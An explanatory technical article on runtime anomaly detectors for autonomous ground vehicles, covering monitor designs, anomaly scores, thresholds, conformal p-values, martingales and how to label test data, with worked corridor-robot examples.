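# Runtime anomaly detection for autonomous ground vehicles: testing methods, metrics and generalisation

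## What does a runtime anomaly detector do on a ground vehicle?

A runtime anomaly detector, or runtime monitor, checks a vehicle's inputs, outputs or motion while the vehicle operates, and raises an alarm when something looks abnormal. Engineers develop these monitors for self-driving cars, off-road vehicles and small indoor robots because neural networks now do much of the driving, and they learn from recorded examples instead of following written rules. A network can drive well in the conditions its training data covered (the nominal conditions) but badly elsewhere, and it shows no outward sign of trouble because it still outputs a steering angle. The monitor has to detect a departure from nominal conditions, called an anomaly, early enough for the vehicle to slow down, stop or call a person.

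### From the sensors to the wheels

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system in four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Cameras, laser scanners and other sensors capture the surroundings. Perception software identifies objects and free space in the data. Planning software predicts how the scene may develop and picks a course, and low-level controllers follow it by steering, accelerating and braking. Some vehicles merge the two middle stages. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) tests a monitor on a small vehicle in which a single neural network converts camera images into steering and throttle commands.

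The monitor runs in parallel with this path, taking a copy of the image or the command and computing an anomaly score, a number that should grow as conditions depart from nominal. While the score stays under a fixed threshold, the driving commands are unchanged. When it crosses the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which can trigger a response that overrides the driving model. Ayerdi and colleagues mention three such responses: handing control to a human driver, reducing speed and stopping completely.

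A monitor can also cover just one stage. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) placed two monitors alongside the perception stage of a Volkswagen ID.3. One compares the objects detected by a camera model and a laser model, and the other checks camera images for content unlike the training data. In a car park, the team put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's way. The camera model detected a truck, the laser model detected no vehicle, and the mismatch triggered an emergency stop. A person lying on the ground set off the image monitor, which also triggered an emergency stop. The demonstration consisted of two staged scenes with no count of false alarms, and the team had not yet tested the planned switch to a simpler backup perception system.

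Regulators also use "monitoring" to mean keeping records of how a fleet performs after deployment, which the UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to do (UN News, 2026). A runtime monitor, by contrast, works within the seconds before a possible accident.

For example, a robot might patrol an office building after its developers trained it on images of tidy, empty corridors. For *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022) recorded this sort of data by steering a small wheeled robot through office and university buildings. They collected 132,838 camera frames and labelled 27,716 of them as showing one of 16 types of anomaly, from small screws on the floor to people walking past.

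One morning the robot approaches a closed glass door of a kind absent from its training images. A laser scanner can detect reflections from glass, more reliably at close range and nearly head-on, according to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026). But the light may also pass straight through the pane, which leaves the door off the robot's map, as Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *GlassGuard*. The driving model therefore keeps commanding full speed ahead. The camera image, however, now contains a metal frame, a handle and some odd reflections. The anomaly score, which has hovered around 0.2 all morning, reaches 0.5 at four metres from the door and 0.7 at three, above the threshold of 0.6. The alarm fires, a stop command replaces the driving model's command, and the robot stops two metres short of the glass.

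The anomaly score may not rise when the vehicle faces a glass pane. Guo and colleagues point out that a camera pointed at glass mostly records what is behind it or reflected in it. The image may therefore look like more corridor. Glass is hard to map even for software built only for that purpose. The best version of their mapping system covered 85% of the glass across nine building-scale scenes.

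### Three places where things go wrong

The glass door is an external anomaly, meaning something unusual in the scene or the sensor data. *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) defines an external anomaly as an occurrence in the surroundings that has a low likelihood under the distribution of the training data. Examples include lost cargo on the road, which is an unknown object; a person on a billboard, which is a known object in a misleading context; and another driver's sudden braking, which is only visible over several images.

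Because the definition refers to training data, a scene can stop being an anomaly once the model has been trained on it. After Aslam and colleagues retrained their model on the recording of the person lying in the car park, the monitor raised no alarm at the same scene. The person was in as much danger as before, but the ordinary perception software now had to recognise them. Nominal conditions also depend on the location. In the corridors that Mantegazza and colleagues filmed, an open door counted as an anomaly because doors there were normally shut.

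An internal anomaly is a fault in the driving model itself, for example because somebody mislabelled part of its training data. The corridor robot might steer towards the wall in a corridor that looks ordinary. An anomaly can also be both internal and external. In Bogdoll's example, a model that has trained on pedestrians but struggles to tell whether one is moving has only an internal anomaly. The anomaly is both kinds if the model struggles to detect a pedestrian in a costume that was absent from the training data. Bogdoll classifies a defective camera pixel as internal because the camera belongs to the vehicle, but the defect reaches the driving model as strange sensor data, much as fog does. For testing a monitor, it is more useful to count broken sensors as external anomalies.

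Faults in the vehicle's motion escape both descriptions. The image may be normal and the command correct while the vehicle does something different. Wheel slip is the common case, and engineers measure it with the slip ratio

κ = (rω − v) / max(rω, v),

where r is the wheel's radius, ω its speed of rotation and v the forward speed of the wheel's centre. If the corridor robot crosses a wet patch with its wheels turning at 1.0 m/s and its body moving at 0.6 m/s, κ is 0.4; a wheel that rolls without slipping has κ = 0. Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues (2025), in *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing*, detect slip on a 1:10-scale racing car by comparing the motion expected from the commands with the motion that an inertial sensor and a laser scanner measure. No camera is involved. (The laser's part in this means that a corridor full of glass could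 conceivably upset the slip detector too.)

A motor or valve can also ignore its command. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025), on heavy-duty wheeled robots, models the signal that actually reaches a wheel's valve as

actual = (1 − ε) × commanded + ε × stray,

with ε between 0 and 1. A healthy actuator has ε = 0. At ε = 1 the command has no effect whatever, which is what happens when a valve sticks or the control signal fails to arrive. An image monitor has no access to such a fault until the vehicle has already drifted somewhere odd.

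### The operational design domain

Claims about a vehicle's safety hold only for stated conditions, which form its operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions in the ODD, as well as the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Draft UN rules, as summarised by the law firm Sidley, call for manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The corridor robot's ODD could be two floors of one building, with dry level ground, lights on and a maximum speed of 1 m/s.

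ODD (operational design domain) is easy to confuse with OOD (out-of-distribution), which means unlike the data a model was trained on. The two ideas overlap but are not the same, as Hodge and colleagues show with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may never learn that sign because the training set has so few pictures of it. The model may also fail to learn a third sign because of the training settings its developers chose. All three signs call for an alarm, even though the last two are within the ODD.

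The glass door, like the rare European sign, falls within the design domain. The building is the right one, the floor is dry and the lights are on, so a checklist of design-domain conditions would not flag the door. The robot therefore depends on a monitor that compares the image itself with past experience.

### Black-box and white-box monitors

A black-box monitor uses only the driving model's inputs and outputs, and perhaps its training data, while a white-box monitor also needs access to the model's internal workings. At the glass door, a black-box monitor might measure how much the camera image differs from the training images, whereas a white-box monitor might examine which parts of the image influenced the steering command. Ayerdi and colleagues also class ensembles as white-box. To build an ensemble, developers train several versions of the network on the same data from different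 starting points. A wide spread among the versions' steering commands signals uncertainty.

Black-box monitors work with almost any driving model, including one whose supplier keeps its internals secret. White-box monitors often work only with networks that have particular features, and some are slow. ThirdEye, for example, maps the image regions that influenced the network's output. To do this, it has to run the network several times per image, which is a heavy load for a small on-board computer.

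Black-box monitors can detect some internal anomalies, such as those caused by a badly trained model, by checking how a network's outputs relate to its inputs. MarMot, the monitor of Ayerdi and colleagues, can mirror the camera image and feed it to the same network a second time. A sound network should return the mirrored steering angle, so a large discrepancy raises the anomaly score. In their 2023 tests on the small physical vehicle, MarMot identified up to 100% of the internal anomalies and up to 65% of the external ones. The usual objection that black-box monitors miss internal anomalies therefore applies to those that only check whether an image looks familiar, which would miss a badly trained model in a familiar corridor, but not to all black-box methods. Bogdoll has since used laser data to compare two models that learned the same task in different ways. Their disagreements exposed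 systematic failures, most often in situations that looked normal, but this comparison cannot detect a mistake that both models make.

### Four outcomes of an alarm decision

Guo and colleagues require a map that includes glass to have "no miss", for safety, and "no spill", for usability, where spill is free space that the map wrongly marks as blocked. An anomaly detector can make the same two kinds of error. It can miss a glass door, so that the robot drives into it, or raise a false alarm that stops the robot in front of an empty corridor.

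Suppose the corridor robot drives 1,000 stretches of corridor, and 20 contain a hazard that should trigger the alarm. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Hazard present | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 correct alarms | 49 false alarms |
| No alarm | 4 missed detections | 931 correct silences |

Four common measures follow from the table:

- **Recall** is the share of hazards that triggered an alarm: 16 / (16 + 4) = 80%.
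- **Precision** is the share of alarms that had a hazard behind them: 16 / (16 + 49) ≈ 25%.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of hazard-free stretches that triggered an alarm: 49 / (49 + 931) = 5%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.38. It is high only when both are high.

Because hazards are rare, three out of four alarms in this example are false even at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. If the stricter setting catches 12 of the 20 hazards with 9 false alarms, precision rises to 57% and F1 improves to 0.59, but the robot hits more doors because missed detections double from four to eight.

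Precision also depends on how many anomalies the testers include. Anomalous frames make up about 17% of the test set of Mantegazza and colleagues, compared with 2% of the stretches in the invented patrol. A detector with the same 80% recall and 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 77% on that test set. Every cell of the table also depends on what counts as a hazard. The anomalies in the same corridors included puddles, which threaten the robot, and harmless hanging strips of cellophane.

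### Corridors, rough ground and roads

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the vehicle does after an alarm. Indoor robots usually stop, which does little harm because they are slow and light, and a halted robot at worst blocks someone's way. Their low speed also gives the monitor more time. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a robot in a 14-metre hallway took one picture every five seconds. At walking pace, a robot covers about seven metres in that time, while a car at 110 km/h would cover about 150 metres. Even indoors, an alarm may come too late for the robot to stop safely, and *Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers in Differential-Drive Mobile Robots* (2026) makes the choice of manoeuvre depend on the remaining reaction distance, the robot's footprint and the motion its motors can actually deliver.

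Off-road vehicles have no lanes or flat floors, and the ground is a main source of trouble, so sensors that measure the vehicle's own motion matter as much as cameras. Stopping on a loose slope may not end the danger. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes a fallback for Spot, a four-legged robot, that changes how it walks instead of stopping it. When the estimated probability of a slip exceeds 0.5, Spot switches to a safer gait, such as a crawl, for 60 seconds and returns to its normal gait if no further slip occurs, so a false alarm slows it for a minute.

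Road cars carry more sensors (the ID.3 used by Aslam and colleagues had three laser scanners, four colour cameras, a depth camera and satellite positioning) and share the road with people who move fast and expect others to keep moving. European law still makes standstill the goal, and the European Commission defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as one that reduces risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. Where the car stops matters, because a car that halts in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it. China's standard GB 44721:2026, published in July 2026, addresses this for cars whose user must take over on request. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if the user fails to take over, the car should aim for the roadside, and stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

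Needless stops also cause problems on city streets. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a driver stuck for 50 minutes behind two motionless robotaxis at a junction. Driving on can be worse. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that in November 2026 California barred Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

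Automated valet parking is an intermediate case between driving on roads and driving in corridors. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits its speed to 30 km/h and requires the vehicle to move immediately to a safe standstill when it detects that it has been damaged. The regulation also lets a car continue after one kind of false alarm, in which it appears to have left its design domain, for example because of a brief error in its estimated position, but then confirms that it is still inside.

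## How do detectors turn sensor data into an alarm?

The choice of anomaly score determines which anomalies a detector can register. The detector raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, which sets how far conditions must depart from nominal and how often false alarms occur. Most detectors smooth the score over recent frames before comparing it with the threshold.

### Reconstruction error

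An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Developers train it on nominal images only, until the rebuilt images closely match the originals. The list is too short to hold every pixel, so the network can rebuild an image only by using regularities in the training images, such as where a floor usually meets a wall. An image without those regularities comes out blurred or wrong, and the size of the difference between the rebuilt image and the original is the anomaly score.

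Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a detector for simulated cars, SelfOracle, on this principle. Its score is the mean squared pixel error

d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) × Σ (x − x′)²,

where x is the camera image, x′ the reconstruction, W and H the width and height in pixels and C the number of colour channels. The sum runs over every pixel and channel. On one simulated drive the error stayed low in sunshine and rose moderately in light rain, as the car began to stray from the centre of the road. It crossed the threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car left the road.

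Heavy rain is easy for an autoencoder to detect because it changes almost every pixel. A small object is much harder to detect because the score is the average error across all pixels. Suppose the corridor robot's camera takes images of 160 × 120 pixels and a dropped tool covers a square of 12 × 12, or 0.75% of the image. If the squared error is 0.25 on the tool and 0.01 everywhere else, the score rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0118. A patterned carpet could easily raise it by as much. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (De Martino, Aromolo et al., 2026) notes that reconstruction methods are prone to false positives in complex or repetitive textures.

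An autoencoder should also miss a badly trained driving model, because its formula doesn't include the steering command. The fault can still trigger an alarm indirectly, but only late, after the vehicle has strayed to a position that the recorded nominal images don't cover. That may be why the autoencoders in the 2023 tests by Ayerdi and colleagues caught at most 12% of such faults on a physical rover, while the best of them caught 79% in simulation.

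*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) makes the score depend partly on the driving model. It weights the reconstruction error by a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel influences the network's output. Fine detail that the autoencoder blurs but that has no effect on the steering then adds little to the score, which should reduce false alarms. The weighting does not help much with a badly trained model, because the map shows which pixels affect the command, not whether the command is right.

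Reconstruction also works on motion data. In *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025) trained a network to forecast the next positions of a robot navigating an office, then reconstruct its own forecast. A poorly reconstructed forecast is unlike those from normal operation, so the detector can raise an alarm before the robot moves abnormally. They tested it with noise in the robot's odometry, its running estimate of its position. A camera-based autoencoder would miss that noise, while this one would miss a puddle until it affected the robot's motion.

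### Disagreement between steering outputs

Another family of scores uses the driving model's answers. For an ensemble of M networks, the score is the standard deviation of the steering commands that they return for the same image:

u = √[ (1/M) × Σ (Oᵢ − Ō)² ],

where Oᵢ is the steering command from network i and Ō is the mean of all M commands. Five networks that return −1°, 0°, 0°, 0° and 1° in a straight corridor have a standard deviation of 0.6°. Suppose the corridor then forks, which it never did in the training data, and the networks return −20°, −20°, 0°, 20° and 20°. The standard deviation jumps to 18°. The mean is still 0°, which would steer the robot straight into the wall between the two branches.

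Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's neurons at each training step, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) describes leaving it on while the vehicle drives. The same image then produces a slightly different steering angle on every pass through the network, and the spread of the angles is the score.

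The share of neurons to switch off needs tuning. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tried rates from 5% to 35% and discarded models with rates above 40% because they could not complete a lap of the simulated track. The same experiments varied the number of passes from 2 to 128 and the ensemble size from 2 to 120 networks. Each extra pass or network adds computing time. Ayerdi and colleagues used ten networks for their ensemble and 16 passes for dropout. At their rover's ten frames a second, dropout takes 160 network runs every second.

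Disagreement between the networks should reveal some internal anomalies that an autoencoder misses. If a share of the training images carry random steering labels, each network fits the noise differently, so their predictions vary. Disagreement should not reveal a mistake that all the networks share. If somebody had swapped left and right in every label, all ten networks would turn the wrong way, with a standard deviation near zero. Similarly, if the pane of the glass door shows what looks like more corridor, every network steers straight ahead.

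Ayerdi and colleagues trained separate networks with active dropout to accompany each driving model, so the spread in their outputs measured the reliability of the training recipe, not of the network driving the vehicle. A fault specific to the driving network, such as a corrupted weights file, would leave the score unchanged.

Isaku and colleagues combined dropout with reconstruction error to classify each forecast as familiar or anomalous, and as confident or uncertain. A confident anomaly can trigger an immediate response, while an uncertain one can go to a person for review. For the office robot, however, about 49% of forecasts were familiar and 51% were anomalous, all of them confident, because the dropout variance never crossed its threshold. Dropout therefore added no information beyond the reconstruction error in that experiment. The researchers suspect overconfidence.

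### Distance from nominal data

A detector can also measure how far a new reading lies from the nominal ones. Plain distance is a poor guide when signals move together. A robot's commanded speed and its measured speed both vary a good deal during a normal run, but they rise and fall as a pair. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

D(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ].

Here x is the vector of current readings, μ the vector of their nominal means, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how much each signal varies and how closely each pair varies together. Suppose the commanded and measured speeds have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above their means, D is about 2.1, which is unremarkable. If the commanded speed is two standard deviations above its mean and the measured speed two below, D is about 8.9, even though each speed is as far from its mean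 as before.

Lin, Khalastchi and Kaminka (2010), in *Detecting Anomalies in Unmanned Vehicles Using the Mahalanobis Distance*, applied this to a robot vacuum cleaner that reported 22 signals ten times a second, including ten sonar ranges and the target and actual speeds. They tied the robot to a weighted cart with a slack string. When the string went taut and the robot stopped or slowed, the Mahalanobis distance jumped. They also stuck a coin to one wheel, and the distance spiked about every five seconds, each time the coin touched the floor.

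The detector's performance depended heavily on which signals it used. The team first searched the nominal data for signals that depended on one another and used only two of them. On recordings from an unmanned aircraft, two strongly related signals gave false alarms on 0.17% of a normal flight held out from the reference data, compared with 34% for unrelated signals. Four related signals did worse than two on every recording. Estimating the covariance matrix well takes much more data when there are more signals.

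The method should catch a broken relationship between signals but is likely to miss a sensor that freezes at an ordinary value. Lin and colleagues tested a frozen sensor on the aircraft, and the distance stayed normal throughout the fault because the sensor often reported that value. When they used the change in each signal instead of its level, the distance rose, but only at the end of the fault.

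Camera images have too many pixels for this kind of covariance matrix, so current detectors measure distance between embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from an image, so that similar scenes get similar lists. Large vision models pretrained on huge, varied collections of images produce good embeddings without further training on driving data.

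Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compared four such models. Their simplest score is the average similarity between the embedding f of a new image and the embeddings fᵢ of the n training images:

c = (1/n) × Σ (f · fᵢ) / (‖f‖ ‖fᵢ‖).

Each term is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows, so 1 − c can serve as an anomaly score. A faster version compares f only with the mean training embedding.

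Average similarity treats the nominal images as one compact cluster, which is a crude description of scenes as varied as a city's streets. Keser and colleagues therefore also trained normalising flows, networks that estimate how densely the training images populate each region of the embedding space. These could miss far fewer anomalies. With embeddings from Grounding DINO, an object-detection model, and a threshold that let 95% of nominal images pass, the flow missed 2% of the street scenes into which a generator had inserted an unfamiliar object, compared with 83% for average similarity.

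The same combination missed none of the images with dense artificial fog, but it missed 36% of those with light fog and 35% of those with real rain. This would be expected of a distance measure, because dense fog moves the embedding far from the training images, while a slightly hazy street stays close to a clear one. The distance alone does not show whether a driving model can cope with the haze. It also cannot be used to identify a badly trained driving model, because the embeddings come from a separate network.

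One embedding for a whole image can also dilute a small obstacle, much as the average pixel error does. PixOOD, the method that de Martino and colleagues adapted for on-board computers, scores each part of the image separately:

1. The vision model DINOv2 cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and computes an embedding for each one.
2. The detector measures the distance from each embedding to the nearest of 1,000 stored prototypes for each of 19 classes, such as road or car. A small classifier also rates how well the patch fits each class.
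3. For each class, the detector converts these two numbers into the share of nominal patches that fit the class no better than this one.
4. The anomaly score is 1 minus the largest of the 19 shares, so a patch scores high only if no known class explains it.

This will probably catch an unfamiliar box lying in the lane but miss a car driving the wrong way, because every patch of that car looks like part of a car.

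De Martino and colleagues raised the speed from 4 to 75 frames a second on a small embedded computer. The usual benchmarks for road obstacles score only the road area, and there they reported an average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) of 87%. When they scored the whole frame, it fell to 0.2%, because buildings, vegetation and other things beside the road produced many false positives. A vehicle could ignore everything off the road, but it would then need a reliable outline of the road, and it would overlook a person about to step off the kerb. The 87% comes from images 2,048 pixels across, while the speed of 75 frames a second applies to images reduced to 640 pixels.

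### Smoothing over recent frames

Any of these scores can jump for a single frame, for example when a lamp flickers. SelfOracle therefore compares the mean of the last k scores with the threshold. Suppose the corridor robot scores ten frames a second and averages the last ten scores. Its usual score is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6. One frame at 0.9 raises the mean to only 0.27, so the detector doesn't raise an alarm.

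Smoothing delays the alarm. If the score jumps to 0.9 and stays there, the mean passes 0.6 after six frames, or 0.6 seconds. In that time the robot covers 60 centimetres at 1 m/s, and a car at 110 km/h covers 18 metres. Smoothing suits fog, which persists, but it can miss a child who appears for half a second between two parked cars, because five frames at 0.9 raise the mean only to 0.55, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

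Ayerdi and colleagues also used the last ten frames but gave the newest score a weight of 1, the next 1/2, and so on down to 1/10, which shortens the delay. Because these weights add up to 2.9, the smoothed score is nearly three times as large as the raw one, so its threshold has to come from scores smoothed the same way.

### Thresholds from nominal driving

Designers usually have plenty of nominal data and few examples of anomalies, so most thresholds depend on nominal scores alone. Lin and colleagues simply chose a value that at least 93% of the nominal readings stayed below. Isaku and colleagues used the nominal mean plus k standard deviations, for example with k = 3. (Keser and colleagues set theirs with a few anomalous images as well as nominal ones, which is easier but assumes that the designer already has a fair sample of what will go wrong.)

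Stocco and colleagues fitted a curve to the nominal errors. If each pixel's error follows a bell curve around zero, the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities with two parameters, the shape α and the rate β. The designer picks an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and sets the threshold at

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

where F(x) is the probability that a nominal error is at most x. In their worked example α is 15 and β is 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038. The thresholds below follow from those two numbers, and the last column assumes ten frames a second.

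| Accepted false-alarm rate per frame (ε) | Threshold (θ) | One false-alarm frame every |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 | 2 seconds |
| 1% | 0.065 | 10 seconds |
| 0.1% | 0.076 | 100 seconds |
| 0.01% | 0.086 | 17 minutes |

A false-alarm rate of 1% of frames would be intolerable on a real vehicle if each such frame caused a stop. Smoothing reduces false alarms because averages vary less than single-frame errors. However, ε is then no longer the true rate, since SelfOracle fits the curve to raw errors but applies the threshold to smoothed ones. The lower rows depend on the far tail of the curve, where there are few nominal frames to check it against. In the 2019 experiments, SelfOracle raised almost no alarms, true or false, at rates below 1%.

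The false alarm rate of the simpler rule, the mean plus three standard deviations, also depends on the shape of the curve. The rule gives false alarms on about 0.13% of frames when scores follow a bell curve and about 0.6% when they follow the Gamma curve above.

Ayerdi and colleagues found that no standard curve fitted the nominal scores of some of their detectors. They took the highest score from seven nominal laps and added 10%:

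threshold = 1.1 × (highest nominal score).

The rule works for any detector, which made it convenient for a comparison, but it has no stated false-alarm rate. It also sets the threshold from a single frame. If the sun shone into the lens for a moment during those seven laps and the score reached 0.5, the threshold becomes 0.55, and fog that scores 0.5 will not trigger the alarm. Recording more laps can raise the threshold but never lower it. A completely blocked lens should still trigger the alarm, because it should score well above anything in the nominal laps.

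### Conformal p-values

Conformal anomaly detection replaces the fitted curve with a ranking. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, set out the standard procedure. The designer splits the nominal data in two, builds the detector on one part, and computes anomaly scores for the other part, the calibration data. Each new frame then gets a p-value:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (number of calibration scores + 1).

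The three highest scores among 19 calibration images from the corridor might be 0.31, 0.38 and 0.45. If a new frame scores 0.36, two calibration scores are at least that high, so p = (2 + 1) / (19 + 1) = 0.15, which is not unusual. If a frame at the glass door scores 0.70, no calibration score is that high, so p = (0 + 1) / (19 + 1) = 0.05.

With 19 calibration images, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, however strange the frame. Raising the alarm at p ≤ 0.01 requires at least 99 images.

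If the detector raises an alarm whenever p ≤ α, the method guarantees that the probability of a false alarm on a nominal frame is at most α. This holds for any anomaly score, whatever its distribution. It requires the calibration frames and the new frame to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a random score would satisfy it and still be useless for detecting anomalies. Calibration rescales the score without adding information, so an autoencoder with conformal p-values still fails to detect a badly trained driving model.

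### Combining p-values over time

A false-alarm probability of 5% for each frame still means one false alarm every two seconds on average. Detectors can do better by accumulating evidence over many frames, and a common tool for this is a martingale. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) explains it as the capital of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with 1 unit, and each frame multiplies the capital by

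ε × p^(ε − 1),

where ε is now a number between 0 and 1 that sets how aggressive the bet is. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 2.24, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.8 nearly halves it. On nominal data the bet is fair at best, so the capital is unlikely ever to grow large. If the detector raises the alarm when the capital reaches 1/α, the probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most α, provided the data are independent and come from one fixed distribution. For a 1% limit, the alarm level is 100.

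Six frames in a row with p = 0.05 raise the capital from 1 to 125 and trigger the alarm. Eleven frames in a row with p = 0.1 also trigger it, although none of them would trigger an alarm alone at the 5% level. A martingale should therefore detect dirt on the lens that makes every frame only slightly odd. It should miss a hazard that lasts three frames, since the capital reaches only 11 even at p = 0.05.

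The first of two difficulties on a moving vehicle is that the gambler's capital shrinks during nominal driving, by nearly a fifth in a typical frame. After a minute, so little remains that it would take a very long time to recover during a real anomaly. Detectors therefore have to restart the bet or limit it to recent frames. This weakens the guarantee, because every restart is another chance of a false alarm.

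The second difficulty is that consecutive camera frames are nearly identical. If the corridor robot waits for a second in front of an unusual but harmless poster, it collects ten or more small p-values, which the martingale counts as separate evidence even though they all reflect the same poster.

Cai and Koutsoukos designed their 2022 detectors around these problems. One of them uses a variational autoencoder, which can produce many slightly different reconstructions of the same image. Each reconstruction yields its own error and p-value, so the detector can fill a martingale from a single frame. To avoid choosing ε, it averages the capital over all values of ε between 0 and 1:

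M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε pₖ^(ε − 1) dε,

where the product runs over the p-values of the reconstructions. A running total then accumulates M from frame to frame, minus a fixed allowance that keeps the total near zero in nominal conditions, and the alarm fires when the total passes a threshold.

Their other detector uses a network that learns to map nominal images close to a central point c. Its score for a new image x is ‖φ(x) − c‖², the squared distance between the network's output φ(x) and c. It produces only one p-value per frame, so its martingale covers a sliding window of recent frames. In a simulated emergency-braking test, both detectors responded in less than a second to rain heavier than the training data contained, as they should. However, a fault in the braking car's own network would not change either detector's score, because both monitor only inputs.

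The formal limit on false alarms does not hold for either detector. Cai and Koutsoukos state that the p-values are not independent within one image or across a window of consecutive frames, so the alarm threshold has to come from trial data. They also shuffle the frames before splitting them into training and calibration data. Frames a tenth of a second apart can then end up in different sets, which probably makes the calibration scores lower than those of a fresh nominal drive and the p-values on that drive too small. Their p-value formula also omits the +1. A frame that scores above all calibration frames therefore gets p = 0, where the betting function is infinite, so any working version needs a lower limit on p.

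Even with independent frames, the guarantee would not fully hold if the detector compared them all with one fixed calibration set. That set may by chance contain images with unusually low anomaly scores. Every later p-value is then a little too small, and the martingale slowly grows on nominal data. For this reason, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which applies martingales to classifiers that screen text prompts, leaves the limit unproven and instead reports false-alarm rates measured over the run lengths it tested.

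## Should a detector be scored on unusual inputs, model errors or accidents?

Before testers can score a detector, they have to label each moment of a drive by whether it should trigger an alarm. They can base the label on whether the input was unusual, whether the driving model made an error, or whether the vehicle went on to crash or fail in some other way. The same detector can score well with one kind of label and badly with another. Only labels based on crashes or other vehicle failures support a claim about safety, although the other two kinds are easier to produce and often more practical during development.

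Suppose the corridor robot has a detector that responds only to unfamiliar images. The table shows four invented moments from one patrol.

| Moment | Detector | Scored on unusual inputs | Scored on model errors | Scored on driving failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New poster on the wall, correct steering | Alarm | Correct | False alarm | False alarm |
| Familiar corridor, one wrong steering command, then recovery | No alarm | Correct | Missed | Correct |
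| Glass door ahead, robot commands full speed | Alarm | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Familiar corridor, robot steers into the wall | No alarm | Correct | Missed | Missed |

The detector is right four times out of four on unusual inputs, twice on driving failures and once on model errors.

### Unusual inputs

Labels for unusual inputs take almost no work to produce. A tester who adds artificial fog to half of the images already knows which half should trigger the alarm. The test needs no driving model and no record of the correct steering angle, so it can start before the driving model exists, and the labels stay valid when developers retrain the model. There is also a safety argument for scoring detectors on unusual inputs, because an unfamiliar state can lead to a failure even if it is not one yet, as *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) points out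 for robots.

The main objection to scoring a detector on unusual inputs is that unusual inputs and dangerous ones are different sets. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the test photos of an image classifier in steps. Its accuracy fell from 94% on the original photos to 80%, 55% and 38%. The tester has to choose the brightness at which a photo counts as unusual, and there is no obvious choice. If it is the first step, a detector that rejects every photo at that brightness discards four right answers for every wrong one.

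A classifier also makes errors on ordinary photos. To measure how much this matters, the team used the labels to simulate a perfect detector of unusual inputs, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch across 54 combinations of test set and network. Photos of object classes that the classifier had never learned should be the easiest case, since every answer on them is wrong. Even in this case, the median recall (the share of errors caught) was below 93%, and it was lower for altered photos and for adversarial ones, which are manipulated to fool the network.

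These figures probably overstate how well the detector works, because recall depends on how many unusual photos the test contains. Suppose a test has 10,000 ordinary photos, on which the classifier makes 630 errors, and 10,000 photos of unknown classes. The perfect detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 photos of unknown classes, which is closer to ordinary driving, it catches 100 of 730, or 14%.

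The target also affects which detector scores best. Of the six real detectors in the same experiments, Outside-the-Box had the highest recall for classifier errors but not for unusual inputs. All of this evidence comes from classifying small photos, so the percentages do not apply to driving.

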